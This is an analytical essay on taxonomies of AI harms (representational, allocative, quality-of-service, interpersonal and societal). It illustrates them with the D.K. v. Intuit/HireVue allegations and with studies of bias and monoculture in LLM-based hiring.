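A legal dispute in the United States is a real example. In the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K., an Indigenous deaf woman, alleges that the software company Intuit denied her a promotion after an automated interview on HireVue's platform. She speaks English with a deaf accent and also uses American Sign Language. According to Public Justice, a legal advocacy group, she had worked for Intuit in seasonal roles since 2019, received good feedback and a bonus every year, and applied for a manager's post in spring 2024 with her supervisor's encouragement.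 The details of her interview that follow are allegations, and the trade publication HR Dive describes even the use of an AI-automated system as alleged.

The quality-of-service harm came first. Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025) reported claims that the platform had no subtitles for some spoken questions and instructions and could not accurately transcribe D.K.'s speech. She asked unsuccessfully for human-made captions, which was extra work that a hearing candidate would not have had. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of research on bias in speech AI, cites a finding that commercial speech recognition in automatically scored job interviews also transcribes second-language speakers less accurately than first-language speakers.

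The lost promotion is an allocative harm, both as an opportunity and as the income that would have come with it. Shelby and colleagues mention job application videos as a case where poor service can lead to allocative harm. This can happen without an automated score. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) describes an experiment in which errors in automatic subtitles lowered people's ratings of both the speaker and the content. A recruiter who watches the recording may therefore think less of a candidate because of the software's mistakes. Accent alone had no effect in the experiment, but the researchers suspected that the voice they had altered to sound American did not sound fully American. They inferred that applicants with non-standard accents could find it harder to get a job, but did not test this on hiring decisions.

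D.K. also allegedly received automated feedback advising her to "practice active listening" (Law and the Workplace, *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool*, 2025). The ACLU presents this as evidence that her disability counted against her. In the taxonomy, the feedback looks like a representational harm because it treats hearing as something every good candidate does. One could reasonably classify it as either erasing deaf people or demeaning them.

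Interpersonal harm is easier to overlook because it would remain even if the transcript were perfect. A candidate who must use the platform to be considered for a job loses some control over how she presents herself, which the taxonomy lists under loss of agency. Software that analysed the recording might also infer a disability or an ethnic background that a candidate chose not to mention. That would be a privacy violation, although nothing in the accounts of D.K.'s case suggests that this happened to her.

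Any societal harm would come from many such interviews. If most employers in an occupation used similar tools, deaf speakers could be shut out of it, and recruiters might get worse at judging answers themselves. One complaint can't establish either harm. The evidence for the five categories is therefore very uneven in this case. Research on other speakers supports the claim about transcription, while the societal harms are reasonable guesses.

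The exercise is still useful in practice because different people would have to act on different entries. The developer of the speech recogniser could train it on more deaf speakers. The employer could pay for human captions or hold the interview in person. Neither could do much about an entire labour market. An engineer who looked only at the word error rate would find the transcription problem but might miss the feedback about listening.

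The example also shows that the categories overlap too much for their totals to be added together, since D.K.'s one interview can appear under every heading. Other researchers would sort the same facts differently. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* divides harms into allocative and representational. It counts reduced productivity, which it calls an "efficiency tax", as an economic loss and therefore an allocative harm. Shelby and colleagues would put a speaker's wasted time under increased labour, a quality-of-service harm. A company that compared totals from the two schemes might think it had reduced one kind of harm when it had only classified the same harm differently.

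### How the authors meant it to be used

Shelby and colleagues warn against treating the taxonomy as complete or using it to measure a system's overall harm. They offer it as a starting point for people who already carry out audits or impact assessments, and as a common vocabulary for colleagues who otherwise use different words for the same thing. They compare it to an accordion, which can stretch or contract while keeping its shape. Someone writing company policy might need only the term "representational harm", whereas an engineer building a test set would need a specific concern, such as an image search that leaves out lesbian weddings. If a product has no users or even a prototype yet, the team can go through the list and ask how each harm might arise. Other researchers have since used the categories to review work on AI and disability.

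The taxonomy does not explain how to find, evaluate or control the harms it names. Shelby and colleagues left this out on purpose because they did not want to prescribe one method for organisations with different needs. As a result, two teams can apply the taxonomy to the same product and get different results, and it includes no criteria for deciding which team did better.

Shelby and colleagues drew mostly on academic work, supplemented by reports from other organisations, and mostly in English. They acknowledge that the literature favours Western perspectives and that this affects which experiences are recognised as harm. For example, people in different cultures understand well-being differently, so a health app built around one society's idea of a good life may be useless or even harmful to people who live another way. A researcher who shares the designers' assumptions may not recognise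 this as a harm. Communities may also describe their experiences in terms that scholars don't use, and some harms may not appear in the scholarship yet. The team could call its coding complete once new texts stopped producing new codes, but reading more of the same literature would not fill these gaps.

Shelby and colleagues also recognise that any classification draws attention to some problems at the expense of others. A product team that has discussed all 20 sub-types may feel that it has finished, even if the harm that matters most for its product is missing from the list or covered only by a broad entry such as "cultural harms". The researchers add that looking only for harms misses bad effects that are more like inconveniences, such as the trouble people go to when they exercise a legal right to move their data elsewhere.

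### Does minimising harms leave the system alone?

Even if the taxonomy had none of these gaps and a company removed every harm it found, some critics would still object that the company had left the source of the harms in place. Johnson (2023), in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, compares harm reduction to whac-a-mole, in which each mole that a player hits soon pops up again. The essay criticises harm minimisation in general and doesn't mention Shelby and colleagues, but a list of harms is an obvious tool for that approach.

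Johnson's first example is a recruitment tool that Amazon developed in 2014. Amazon removed information about applicants' identities in the hope of avoiding bias, but the tool learned from ten years of employment data in an industry dominated by men. It lowered an applicant's score for any sign that she was a woman, so hiding one sign would leave the others. Johnson draws on *Algorithmic Reparation*, a 2021 paper by Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang, who propose that such a tool instead openly consider gender and give extra weight to women, trans and non-binary applicants. Johnson thinks even this would not go far enough, because the underlying problem is how the technology industry distributes power and opportunity.

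The second example, from the communications scholar Mike Ananny, is about who gets to say what went wrong. Ananny served on a task force at the University of Southern California that examined software for detecting cheating in remote exams. The task force confirmed that the software made more errors with dark-skinned students than with light-skinned ones. One could blame the training data, the assumption that every student has a quiet room, the lecturers who accepted the software's warnings without question, or the university's reliance on large classes and minimal labour. The vendor can fix a problem in the data privately, but students and the public have a claim to be involved if the fault lies in how the university teaches.

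In the job interview example, the objection is that a vendor could fix the transcription, mark the quality-of-service harm as resolved and sell more copies of a product that still makes people talk to a screen to get a job. A company might use a harm list this way, but the objection represents the views of Shelby and colleagues less fairly. They write that remedying sociotechnical harms takes social and cultural change as well as technical fixes, and they cite *Algorithmic Reparation* themselves. Their list also includes required use of a technology, labour exploitation and digital divides, none of which a vendor could remove by improving a model.

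They could add that people who want to transform a system need to know whom it is hurting. The task force in Johnson's own example established the difference in error rates, which gave its members something to explain. If they had started with the university's business model, they might have made a good argument about large classes without discovering that the software treated dark-skinned students worse.

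This reply is more convincing as a defence of the list than of how companies are likely to use it. Shelby and colleagues wrote for people who work on a product and can usually change only that product. These people can act quickly on a poor transcript but have no authority over how employers hire, so the structural harms on the list are the most likely to go unaddressed. Shelby and colleagues hoped the taxonomy would encourage further research with marginalised communities and more rigorous methods for reducing harm, but they did not say who should take responsibility for a harm that no product team can fix.

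## The view that the categories carry over and can be extended

Some researchers think general-purpose models need no new theory of harm. A model with thousands of uses can hurt people in more situations than a credit scorer can, but on this view it mostly hurts them in familiar ways. These researchers therefore recommend keeping the existing lists of harms and adding to them.

### Why a list of effects might last

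The argument starts from needs that don't depend on computers: people need to stay healthy, earn a living, have other people's respect, keep some things private and hold roughly accurate beliefs about the world. A new technology can threaten these interests more often, more cheaply or by an unfamiliar route, but the damage is usually of a kind people have suffered before. A man whose acquaintances wrongly come to believe he is a thief loses his good name whether they heard it from a neighbour, a newspaper or a chatbot. If there are only so many ways to demean, exclude, impoverish or deceive people, a list of those ways should still apply when the technology changes.

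Stereotypes about doctors are a good example. Katzman and colleagues worried about an image tagger that labels female doctors as nurses. Shelby and colleagues illustrate stereotyping with a language model that writes "women doctors" as if the word "doctor" alone meant a man. Although the tagger picks a tag from a list and the language model composes a sentence, both repeat the same stereotype about women.

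Shelby and colleagues also had general-purpose models partly in mind. They named large generative models, which perform different tasks across many uses, as a case where practitioners find it especially hard to check a system for every harm. They therefore widened definitions that Katzman and colleagues had written for image taggers. In the original definition, a tagger erases a group when it fails to tag the group's members or belongings correctly. In the wider definition, erasure occurs when people, attributes or objects associated with a group are systematically absent or under-represented, which can apply to a program that writes stories and has no tags. The change was easy to make, which suggests that the idea of erasure doesn't depend on tagging. But the wider definition is harder to apply. Anyone can check whether a list of tags includes a menorah, but judging whether menorahs are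 under-represented requires a view about how many there ought to be.

### Extensions from 2021 to 2024

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) lists 21 risks in six areas. The team, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, finished it in summer 2021, before Shelby and colleagues began collecting texts. They used the older distinction between allocative and representational harm, and acknowledged that several of their risks were neither new nor exclusive to language models. The last column of the table roughly matches their areas to Shelby and colleagues' categories, though neither team proposed this matching.

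| Area and number of risks | Source of the risks | Example | Nearest category in the later list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity (4) | The model reproduces unjust or abusive patterns in its training text | A definition of "family" that leaves out single parents | Representational, allocative, quality-of-service |
| Information hazards (3) | The model reveals or infers private or dangerous information | A leak of personal data | Mainly interpersonal |
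| Misinformation (3) | The model treats false or poor-quality statements as probable | Bad medical advice | Interpersonal, societal |
| Malicious uses (4) | A person sets out to do harm | A personalised scam | Depends on what the person does |
| Human-computer interaction (3) | Conversation leads users to trust or confide in a program | A user giving away private information | Interpersonal, representational |
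| Automation, access and environment (4) | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | Worse jobs | Mainly societal |

Most of the damage in the table fits into the later list. The 2021 taxonomy differs in how much information it contains about causes. "Malicious uses", for example, is a cause of damage rather than a kind of damage. The victim of a personalised scam loses money, as victims of other scams do. Weidinger and colleagues paid attention to causes because the origin of a risk can suggest a remedy. If a model leaks private data from its training text, the developer can start by removing such data.

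There was already evidence that the old terms described the new models. Weidinger and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-3, an early general-purpose language model from OpenAI, drew an analogy between "Muslim" and "terrorist" in 23% of cases and between "Jewish" and "money" in 5%, which is stereotyping in the ordinary sense. Other stereotypes appear only across many outputs. A program that writes fantasy stories might give each one a male villain, which is unobjectionable in any single story, and a reader would need to read many of them to notice that no villain is a woman. Katzman and colleagues' method of comparing how often different groups receive a tag could probably be adapted to detect this.

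The 2021 taxonomy left out some things on purpose, including harms to the workers who label training data and dangers that depend on far more capable systems. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, filled the first of these gaps. They developed their framework in workshops with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government, and then refined it with other researchers. It has two lists. The first contains seven impacts that a tester can examine in a "base system", meaning a model or its components before anyone has chosen a use for it:

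- stereotyped or otherwise biased portrayals of social groups
- the cultural values a model reflects, and output that some cultures find offensive
- disparate performance
- how well personal data are protected
- what the system costs in money
- damage to the environment, including carbon emissions
- the labour of preparing data and moderating content

The second list has five impacts on people and society: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. Solaiman and colleagues linked every impact in the first list to at least one in the second, so a finding about a model can suggest what to investigate once people use it.

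"Disparate performance" is another name for quality-of-service harm. Allocative harm is not on the first list, presumably because a model can't affect who gets a loan until someone puts it to use. Solaiman and colleagues accept that tests without a context give only narrow insights, but think they are still worthwhile for finding patterns that would be unacceptable in any context.

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, relied most directly on the idea that effects outlast technologies. They thought existing taxonomies served practitioners and governments and neglected the general public, who need to recognise a harm before they can report it. A working group of more than 25 volunteers settled on nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms. The types are:

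- autonomy
- physical
- psychological
- reputational
- financial and business
- human rights and civil liberties
- societal and cultural
- political and economic
- environmental

The group classified harms instead of causes or risks so that the taxonomy would not depend on any technology or context of use. When drafting the definitions, they consulted human rights charters, including the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. If a list of interests that old helps to classify what chatbots do, that is some evidence that the interests are stable.

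Abercrombie and colleagues expected most additions to their taxonomy to be specific harms, but wrote that new types of harm "will almost certainly have to be added" too. They think a fixed classification suits plants and animals better than harms from new technology. They had not yet tested the taxonomy on anyone outside the working group, so it is unclear how well the public can use it.

### What newer taxonomies keep

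*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) applies the older terms representational, allocative and quality-of-service harm to language models almost unchanged. It adds that quality-of-service harm, a gap in performance between groups of users, can lead to both representational and allocative harm.

*LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) reorganises the list more thoroughly. It reviews 200 sources and groups harms by the stage at which they arise: before release, in a model's direct output, through misuse, across society, and in later applications. Representational harm remains as one of three kinds of output harm. Allocative harm no longer has its own heading, and the rejection of a job applicant would presumably go under "high-stakes decision making". *LAAF* (2026), a survey of who should be responsible for language model harms, uses nearly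 the same five stages. Grouping by stage suits that purpose because different parties can be responsible at different stages. The developer and its contractors are responsible for underpaying data labellers, whereas a hospital may share responsibility for a clinical error if it let a model's output replace a doctor's judgement.

The similarity between so many teams' lists is less reassuring than it first seems because the teams did not work independently. Chen and colleagues name the earlier taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues as one of the sources for their own. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from many published documents, started from the same taxonomy because it was highly cited, had been updated several times and shared many categories with other lists. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a study of incidents, combines all nine of Abercrombie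 and colleagues' types with categories from Weidinger and colleagues and from a study of privacy.

Chen and colleagues also organised their literature search by harms they had already named, using phrases such as "stereotype amplification" and "carbon footprint". This search was unlikely to find a harm that had no name yet. The agreement between taxonomies shows that researchers find the categories usable, but it is weak evidence that they are complete.

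### Three places to look for one harm

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, extended the older work differently. They kept six broad areas of harm, similar to those of 2021, and asked where an evaluator should look for each. They borrowed a principle from safety engineering, that testing each component separately can't show whether a complicated system is safe, because accidents also come from how the parts and the people interact. Their framework has three layers, which they illustrate with misinformation.

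**Capability.** Evaluators first examine the system and its outputs. For text, they can compare a model's statements with a reference such as Wikipedia, or ask questions likely to elicit popular falsehoods. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether an output will mislead people. A generated video of a cat scuba diving is unlikely to fool anyone, even though it is false. A genuine photograph can also mislead if it accompanies a false claim. Evaluators therefore also need to consider how believable an output is and whether it concerns an important subject, such as a protest shortly before an election.

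Evaluation at the human interaction layer tests whether people believe the output. Researchers can ask participants to tell real content from generated content, or measure their opinions before and after they use a system. The results depend on who the participants are. In one study that Weidinger and colleagues cite, people were better at spotting fake videos when the person shown matched them demographically. Remedies also need testing at this layer, because labelling some content as fake can make people more inclined to believe unlabelled content.

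Systemic impacts appear only after many people have used a system for some time. To study them, researchers can track public trust in the news or estimate how much online information is synthetic and false. One study compared places with different levels of access to an AI system by their activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. A fall in activity could mean that people are contributing less to a shared source of knowledge, even if all the AI's answers are correct.

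In May 2023, a generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. Misinformation was the problem at all three layers. The program's ability to make a convincing picture belongs to the capability layer, people's belief in the picture to the human interaction layer, and the false news reports and the fall in share prices to the systemic layer. An evaluator who had tested only the image generator would have found a hazard, in the sense used earlier, but could not have known whether anyone would be harmed.

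The layers therefore add places to look for harm but no new kinds of harm. With six areas of harm and three layers, an evaluator has 18 combinations to check. Weidinger and colleagues write that evaluators can detect the same broad areas of harm at every layer. They also stress that the layers have no fixed order and that the boundaries between them are gradual. For example, someone who tries to make a model misbehave is testing its capabilities and also finding out how much effort a malicious user would need.

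The team similarly found that none of the six broad areas was new in systems that combine text, images and sound, although the harms could take new forms. The caption "these smell bad" is harmless beside a picture of a skunk but may be harassment beside a picture of a group of people. A tester who checked the words and the pictures separately would miss the harassment. Google Photos had the same difficulty with the tag "gorillas", and the harm in both cases is an old one.

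Weidinger and colleagues go further and claim that "the underlying risk area remains" as systems become more capable. Their example is bias and toxicity in language software, which researchers knew about before generative AI and which later became more complex. This supports the claim that old risk areas persist, but it doesn't show that no new ones will appear. Both claims must hold for the view that the categories carry over to rule out fundamentally new harms.

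### Can a category be too wide?

A harm taxonomy can cover any new technology if its categories are vague enough. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, propose 66 harms in eleven categories, and intend the categories to stay stable as new harms are added. They report that the list covers every harm in a collection of more than 1,500 incidents. But one of the 66 entries is "AI and Automation Harm", which could cover every AI incident by itself.

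They also asked whether removing each category would make some morally important harm impossible to express, and found that it would for all eleven. This test can rule out redundant categories but can't identify missing ones. The list has 66 entries, but none is specifically for stereotyping. The closest is algorithmic discrimination against an individual, listed under financial or occupational harm. A developer worried about the Muslim and terrorist analogy would get more help from Shelby and colleagues' much shorter list.

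If "societal harm" can cover anything that happens to a society, no discovery about AI could show that the taxonomy had failed. A fairer test is whether people using the categories classify a case the same way, and whether the classification is informative. Abercrombie and colleagues checked for agreement by having volunteers classify 39 incidents over nine rounds, and the group revised definitions that produced conflicting answers. But people can also agree on an uninformative classification, such as putting all 39 incidents in a single category called "harm".

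Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) give evidence for and against this view in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*. They think four broad categories (allocative, representational, interpersonal and social-system harms) appear to cover most of the more specific harms in earlier work. But they also complain that it is often unclear what harm a test for a broad category actually measures. They compared three tests for stereotyping. One counts words that mark a group as different from an assumed norm, another compares how positive a model's sentences are when only the group or occupation changes, and the third scores the emotions associated with individual words. A model could do well on one and badly on another, and there is no obvious way to combine the results.

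Narrower categories can help, but only if somebody knows which harms belong in them. *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) compares general lists of language model harms with harms that teachers and makers of educational software raised in interviews. The two match exactly on technical harms: toxic content, biased content, privacy violations and false statements. They differ much more on broader effects. The general lists include environmental damage and unequal power, while the interviewees talked about students learning less and developing fewer social skills, and teachers having more work and less control over it.

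A defender of the carry-over view can reasonably reply that these concerns fit the old categories. Teachers' loss of control is a loss of agency, and students who learn less have lost an opportunity, although Shelby and colleagues would call it an allocative harm only if the students came from a marginalised group. So the categories carry over as a way of recording harms already noticed. This is useful because a regulator can then count similar complaints from schools and hospitals together. It is much less clear that a developer who read "loss of agency" on a list would have thought of teachers.

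One response is to attach more information to each entry, which would give developers far more to work with than a heading. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) proposes recording who could be hurt, what kind of harm they could suffer, and what has to happen before the harm occurs. A stereotype can hurt a person who merely reads it, whereas generated abuse may do its main damage only when somebody posts it.

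But the card is also the part most likely to need rewriting when the model is put to a new use. Abercrombie and colleagues expect the upper levels of their framework to be more stable than the lower ones, as do Khan and Prithula of theirs, but most of the practical guidance is in the lower levels. A developer who has only the heading "loss of agency" may add an opt-out button for students, tick the heading off, and never consider how the product affects a teacher's working day.

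## The view that harm can be classified only for a particular use

If developers have to rewrite the useful detail in a harm taxonomy for every new product, its general headings may add very little. Wang and colleagues come close to this conclusion. The team includes Solon Barocas, who helped draw the distinction between allocative and representational harm in 2017, and Andrew Selbst, who helped describe the abstraction traps. They write about regulation rather than harm taxonomies, but they argue that testing a model apart from its uses cannot adequately reveal concrete harms. This matters for taxonomies because people must be able to find a harm at a given level before they can classify it there.

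### Why the model is a poor target

Programs that score borrowers, screen tenants or rank job applicants all help somebody make a decision about a person. Wang and colleagues think this shared function allowed regulators to write one set of rules for all of them. A rejected tenant and a rejected borrower can both reasonably expect notice, an explanation and protection from discrimination. A general-purpose model can do these jobs too, but it can also write software, where the worry is security flaws, or advertisements, where the worry may be different. All its uses share only technical features, such as the model's size or the amount of computing used to train it. These features are easy for regulators to measure but are poor guides to who might be harmed. Rules that target the model therefore tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

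General-purpose models are also harder to evaluate because they aren't built for a particular use. Someone testing a résumé ranker has a clear target and a known kind of input, and a colleague with the same test cases should get the same figures. A general-purpose model has no such target, and users may ask it anything, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. Those scores are often only weakly related to performance at a real job. Results are also hard to reproduce, because different instructions or fine-tuning can make the same model behave very differently on what looks like the same task. Wang and colleagues consider the framing trap "largely unavoidable" for anyone who evaluates the model alone.

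Some experimental evidence supports this view. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) compared five models on five collections of prompts and found that fairness risks varied more between the collections than between the models. This suggests that an employer would learn more from testing a model on its own applications than from comparing published scores, although the collections were academic datasets, not requests from real customers.

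General-purpose models also involve areas of law that had little to do with credit scoring. A model can produce a near copy of a copyrighted story, accuse a real person of an invented crime, or imitate a relative's voice in a fraudulent phone call. Some experts fear that it could help someone make a biological weapon. Each problem has its own legal tradition and specialists. For example, a fairness audit would not help a man whom a chatbot falsely accuses of theft, because he needs a libel lawyer.

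The last difference is the chain of companies behind a product. The developer of a task-specific system often works with the customer, so both can foresee most of the possible harms. One company may train a general-purpose model, another adapt it and a third build it into an app. Legal liability usually depends on what a company could foresee, which is why courts do not hold telephone makers responsible for crimes that people plan by phone. Under American product law, the supplier of a sound component is also generally not liable for the finished product unless it played a substantial role in the assembly. To apply this rule, a court must be able to tell the component from the product. Fine-tuning alters the model itself, so a court might have to reconstruct who changed what and which change caused the harm.

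The arguments from generality and evaluation are directly relevant to classification. The other two mainly show that it is harder to decide who should deal with a harm.

### What regulators should do instead

Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators generally target applications and their consequences rather than technical features. In their example from farming, European law restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which the rules did not cover, although the random genetic changes they cause may be just as risky. A rule based on the amount of computing used in training could fail similarly, exempting a small model that spreads misinformation while restricting a large one that predicts the climate.

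Some proponents of this view would allow technical rules as a last resort, if rules about conduct are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs. One candidate is a requirement that image generators include filters against sexual images of real people, because users can make such images immediately, cheaply and in large numbers. The European Union's AI Act already combines the two approaches. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that most of the Act regulates systems, but its provisions on general-purpose AI, which were missing from the first draft, regulate models.

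Finally, Wang and colleagues advise regulators to examine the whole "risk chain", the steps from intention to damage. A would-be bioterrorist, for example, needs knowledge, materials, a laboratory and time for testing. They recommend that regulators list these obstacles, work out which existing rules depend on them, and ask which obstacles AI could weaken. A model that explains the biology lowers one obstacle, but controls on the sale of dangerous materials may still work.

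When Wang and colleagues make an exception for technical rules, they also concede that some harms can be classified before the particular use is known. A regulator who requires a filter against sexual images of real people has identified the harm, and roughly who suffers it, before knowing which app will use the model. Their argument therefore doesn't need the stronger claim that harm can be classified *only* for a particular use.

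### Duties when nobody knows the use

A company that releases a general-purpose model has to decide how to address harm before most of the model's uses exist. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) consider which duties are feasible at that point and propose requiring procedures instead of results. Regulators can reasonably apply the four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates between groups, to a hiring tool, but a general-purpose model may never be used to select anyone.

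They divide the duties between providers, who make a model available to others, and deployers, who build it into a product or use it in their own work. Providers should correct obvious faults, such as a dataset in which every picture of some group is offensive. They should also study how their training decisions affect later products, and disclose which deployers use the model and in which fields. Deployers, who are closer to the people affected, should disclose what the product is for, how it personalises its answers and which social groups its users belong to. Information about these groups might go only to auditors, because being identified can endanger some people, such as non-citizens.

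Deployers should evaluate the product before and after release, with real and artificial data, and with outside evaluators as well as their own staff, because different methods reveal different harms. For example, users may report a shocking answer but are less likely to notice that a system consistently leaves out a group of people. An audit of past outputs could reveal that omission.

Raman and colleagues point out that removing bias from a model before anyone uses it would take away abilities that some users need. Old American property deeds sometimes contain clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a house, and a model trained to avoid racist language may no longer be able to find these clauses. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about several technical definitions of fairness. A lender may want a model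 to ignore gender, but a doctor needs to know whether a patient is pregnant. Removing every characteristic that is sensitive in some use would leave too little information for any use. The argument is conceptual, not a mathematical proof, and Anthis and colleagues accept that a definition designed for general-purpose models might avoid this problem.

The division of duties works less well for a chatbot that people can ask about anything. The same company may be both provider and deployer, and the use changes with each new question. It is also unclear how specific a use has to be. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a broad use case, such as hiring and promotion, from a use, such as analysing videos of interviews. It also considers the context, including who will see the results. Even an exact description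 of the task would have missed the difference in the earlier example of the ranking program, where the head office and the branch had the same use for it but only the branch manager rejected people without reading their files.

### One model, three uses

Suppose three customers build products on the same language model. An employer screens job applications, a publisher sells personalised stories for children, and a law firm drafts contracts and court papers. Wang and colleagues mention all three uses but do not apply harm categories to them. In the table, the five categories of Shelby and colleagues are applied to each use and then to the model alone. The harms listed under the three uses are possibilities rather than recorded cases.

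| Category | Screening applicants | Children's stories | Legal drafting | The model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | A summary treats mothers' career breaks as a lack of ambition | Disabled characters appear only as objects of pity | A draft will assumes that every couple is a husband and wife | A tendency to repeat stereotypes in tests |
| Allocative | Qualified older applicants get no interviews | Hardly any | Faulty papers cost immigrant clients their benefits | None, since nobody has applied for anything |
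| Quality-of-service | Second-language speakers have to rewrite perfectly clear applications | Stories in Welsh are full of mistakes | Clients who use a less common language get worse drafts | A gap in accuracy between languages or dialects |
| Interpersonal | The employer learns from the model's inference that an applicant is pregnant | A story terrifies a child | A client's secrets reach an outside company | An ability to infer private facts |
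| Societal | Many employers reject the same people | Children everywhere hear much the same stories | Courts waste time checking invented cases | Energy use, and the treatment of data workers and of authors whose books the developer copied |

Except in the societal row, a description of the model alone can identify only a hazard or the absence of harm. A provider should want to know about the hazards, but knowing about them doesn't settle who would suffer, how badly, or whether the employer, the publisher or the law firm should act. Sometimes it isn't even clear that a property of the model is a fault. The publisher is paying for the model's readiness to invent plausible details, which could ruin a court filing. Piorkowski and colleagues draw the same contrast between summarising search results, where invention matters a great deal, and brainstorming for creative writing, where it may not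 matter at all.

Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, proposes that testers can still grade the severity of a behaviour on the model alone, based on how dangerous the response is and how hard a person has to work to get it. Dangerous advice is more severe if the model gives it in ordinary conversation than if it takes an elaborate trick to get it. In this scheme, risk depends on who uses the application, what information it handles and what the organisation does with the answers. *HALF* (2025) includes the application in the score by weighting fairness tests according to how serious the harm would be in each use, which depends partly on whether anyone could correct it afterwards.

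### Harms that precede any use

A poorly paid data labeller and an author whose books a developer copied without permission have grounds for complaint even if nobody ever uses the model. Washington (2025) cites two such complaints in *Fragile Foundations*. Getty Images sued Stability AI for training on its photographs, and the novelist John Grisham is one of many authors who have sued OpenAI. These plaintiffs often have to prove that a model contains their work, even though the companies refuse to disclose what they trained it on. An audit of the law firm's drafting tool would not help them. Raman and colleagues want providers to be open about labour practices and intellectual property. They also suggest reporting energy use by region, which could reveal whether poorer communities bear more of the burden.

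These cases refute the claim that every harm can be classified only for a particular use. Energy is only partly an exception to that claim, because a model consumes electricity each time somebody uses it as well as during training. The cases also give a developer little help with the rest of the table. Knowing how a company treated its data workers does not help an employer foresee which applicants will lose an interview. Wang and colleagues could accept all of this and keep their main argument, since they themselves discuss copyright claims over training data.

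### One flaw in many products

A fault in a popular model might reappear in thousands of products, and auditors who examined each product separately could mistake it for thousands of small, unrelated problems. This objection depends on whether faults survive when customers adapt the model. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies mostly found a model's original biases to be a poor predictor of its biases after fine-tuning. Many of those studies used older models such as BERT. Sivakumar and colleagues instead tested four open models that a customer might adapt just by writing instructions.

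In their main test, each sentence mentioned two occupations and a pronoun, and the model had to decide which person the pronoun referred to. The researchers measured how much more often the model chose each occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". The results with and without instructions had a correlation of at least 0.94 for every model, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The pattern of bias was therefore nearly the same with instructions, but the bias could be smaller. In the largest model, Llama 3 70B, simple instructions reduced the average bias from 22% to 10%. An employer might therefore inherit a stereotype from the provider's model, but in a much weaker form.

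Even a small bias can matter if the same person encounters it everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes Kyle Behm, who was rejected repeatedly and eventually learned that all the companies he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently scored him lower because of a mental health condition. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, 4% of people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics failed the screening for all ten, more than would be expected by chance. Both hiring tools were task-specific, so the problem is not limited to general-purpose models.

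In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for the same effect in ten language models from ten providers. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. If each model had picked its favourites at random, about 1% of candidates would have met this definition, and if all the models had agreed completely, about half would have. The actual figure was 5.6% for models with only their initial training and 17.3% after the additional training that teaches models to follow instructions.

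Most of this rise came from greater agreement about candidates' qualifications. Employers may welcome that agreement, and somebody has to lose each comparison. But the additional training made eight of the ten models less favourable to older candidates. After it, the exclusion rate averaged 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Buying models from different providers might not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes.

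Bone and colleagues conclude that auditing models in isolation is not enough. Auditing one employer at a time would not be enough either, so their finding is a serious objection to assessing each product separately. It gives much weaker support to classifying harm without reference to a use, because the researchers had to choose hiring as the task before they could recognise exclusion. If nine models agreed on a name for a character in a story, it would hardly matter. The finding does support the duty of providers to disclose their customers, because an auditor who knew which employers shared a model could check whether they were rejecting the same people.

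### When the deployer cannot reach the cause

An employer may discover a harm and still be unable to remove its cause. The study *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women when they assessed Japanese-style résumés. Telling the models to disregard names and gender did not eliminate the bias in any of them. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that anti-bias instructions failed once the test included realistic details, such as the company's name or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12%. The researchers reliably reduced the bias by finding and neutralising patterns in a model's internal activity that corresponded to race and gender. An employer that rents a closed model over the internet can't do this, because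 it has no access to that activity.

Customers often cannot find out how a model was made. Piorkowski and colleagues note that customers may have only the provider's documents and public test results. Pinacho-Davidson agrees that customers are in no position to demand proper scrutiny of a provider, but takes this as a reason to concentrate on the application, where they can at least observe what happens and keep records. This is sensible advice for customers, but it would be less sensible as a policy for regulators, who may be able to demand the information that customers cannot get.

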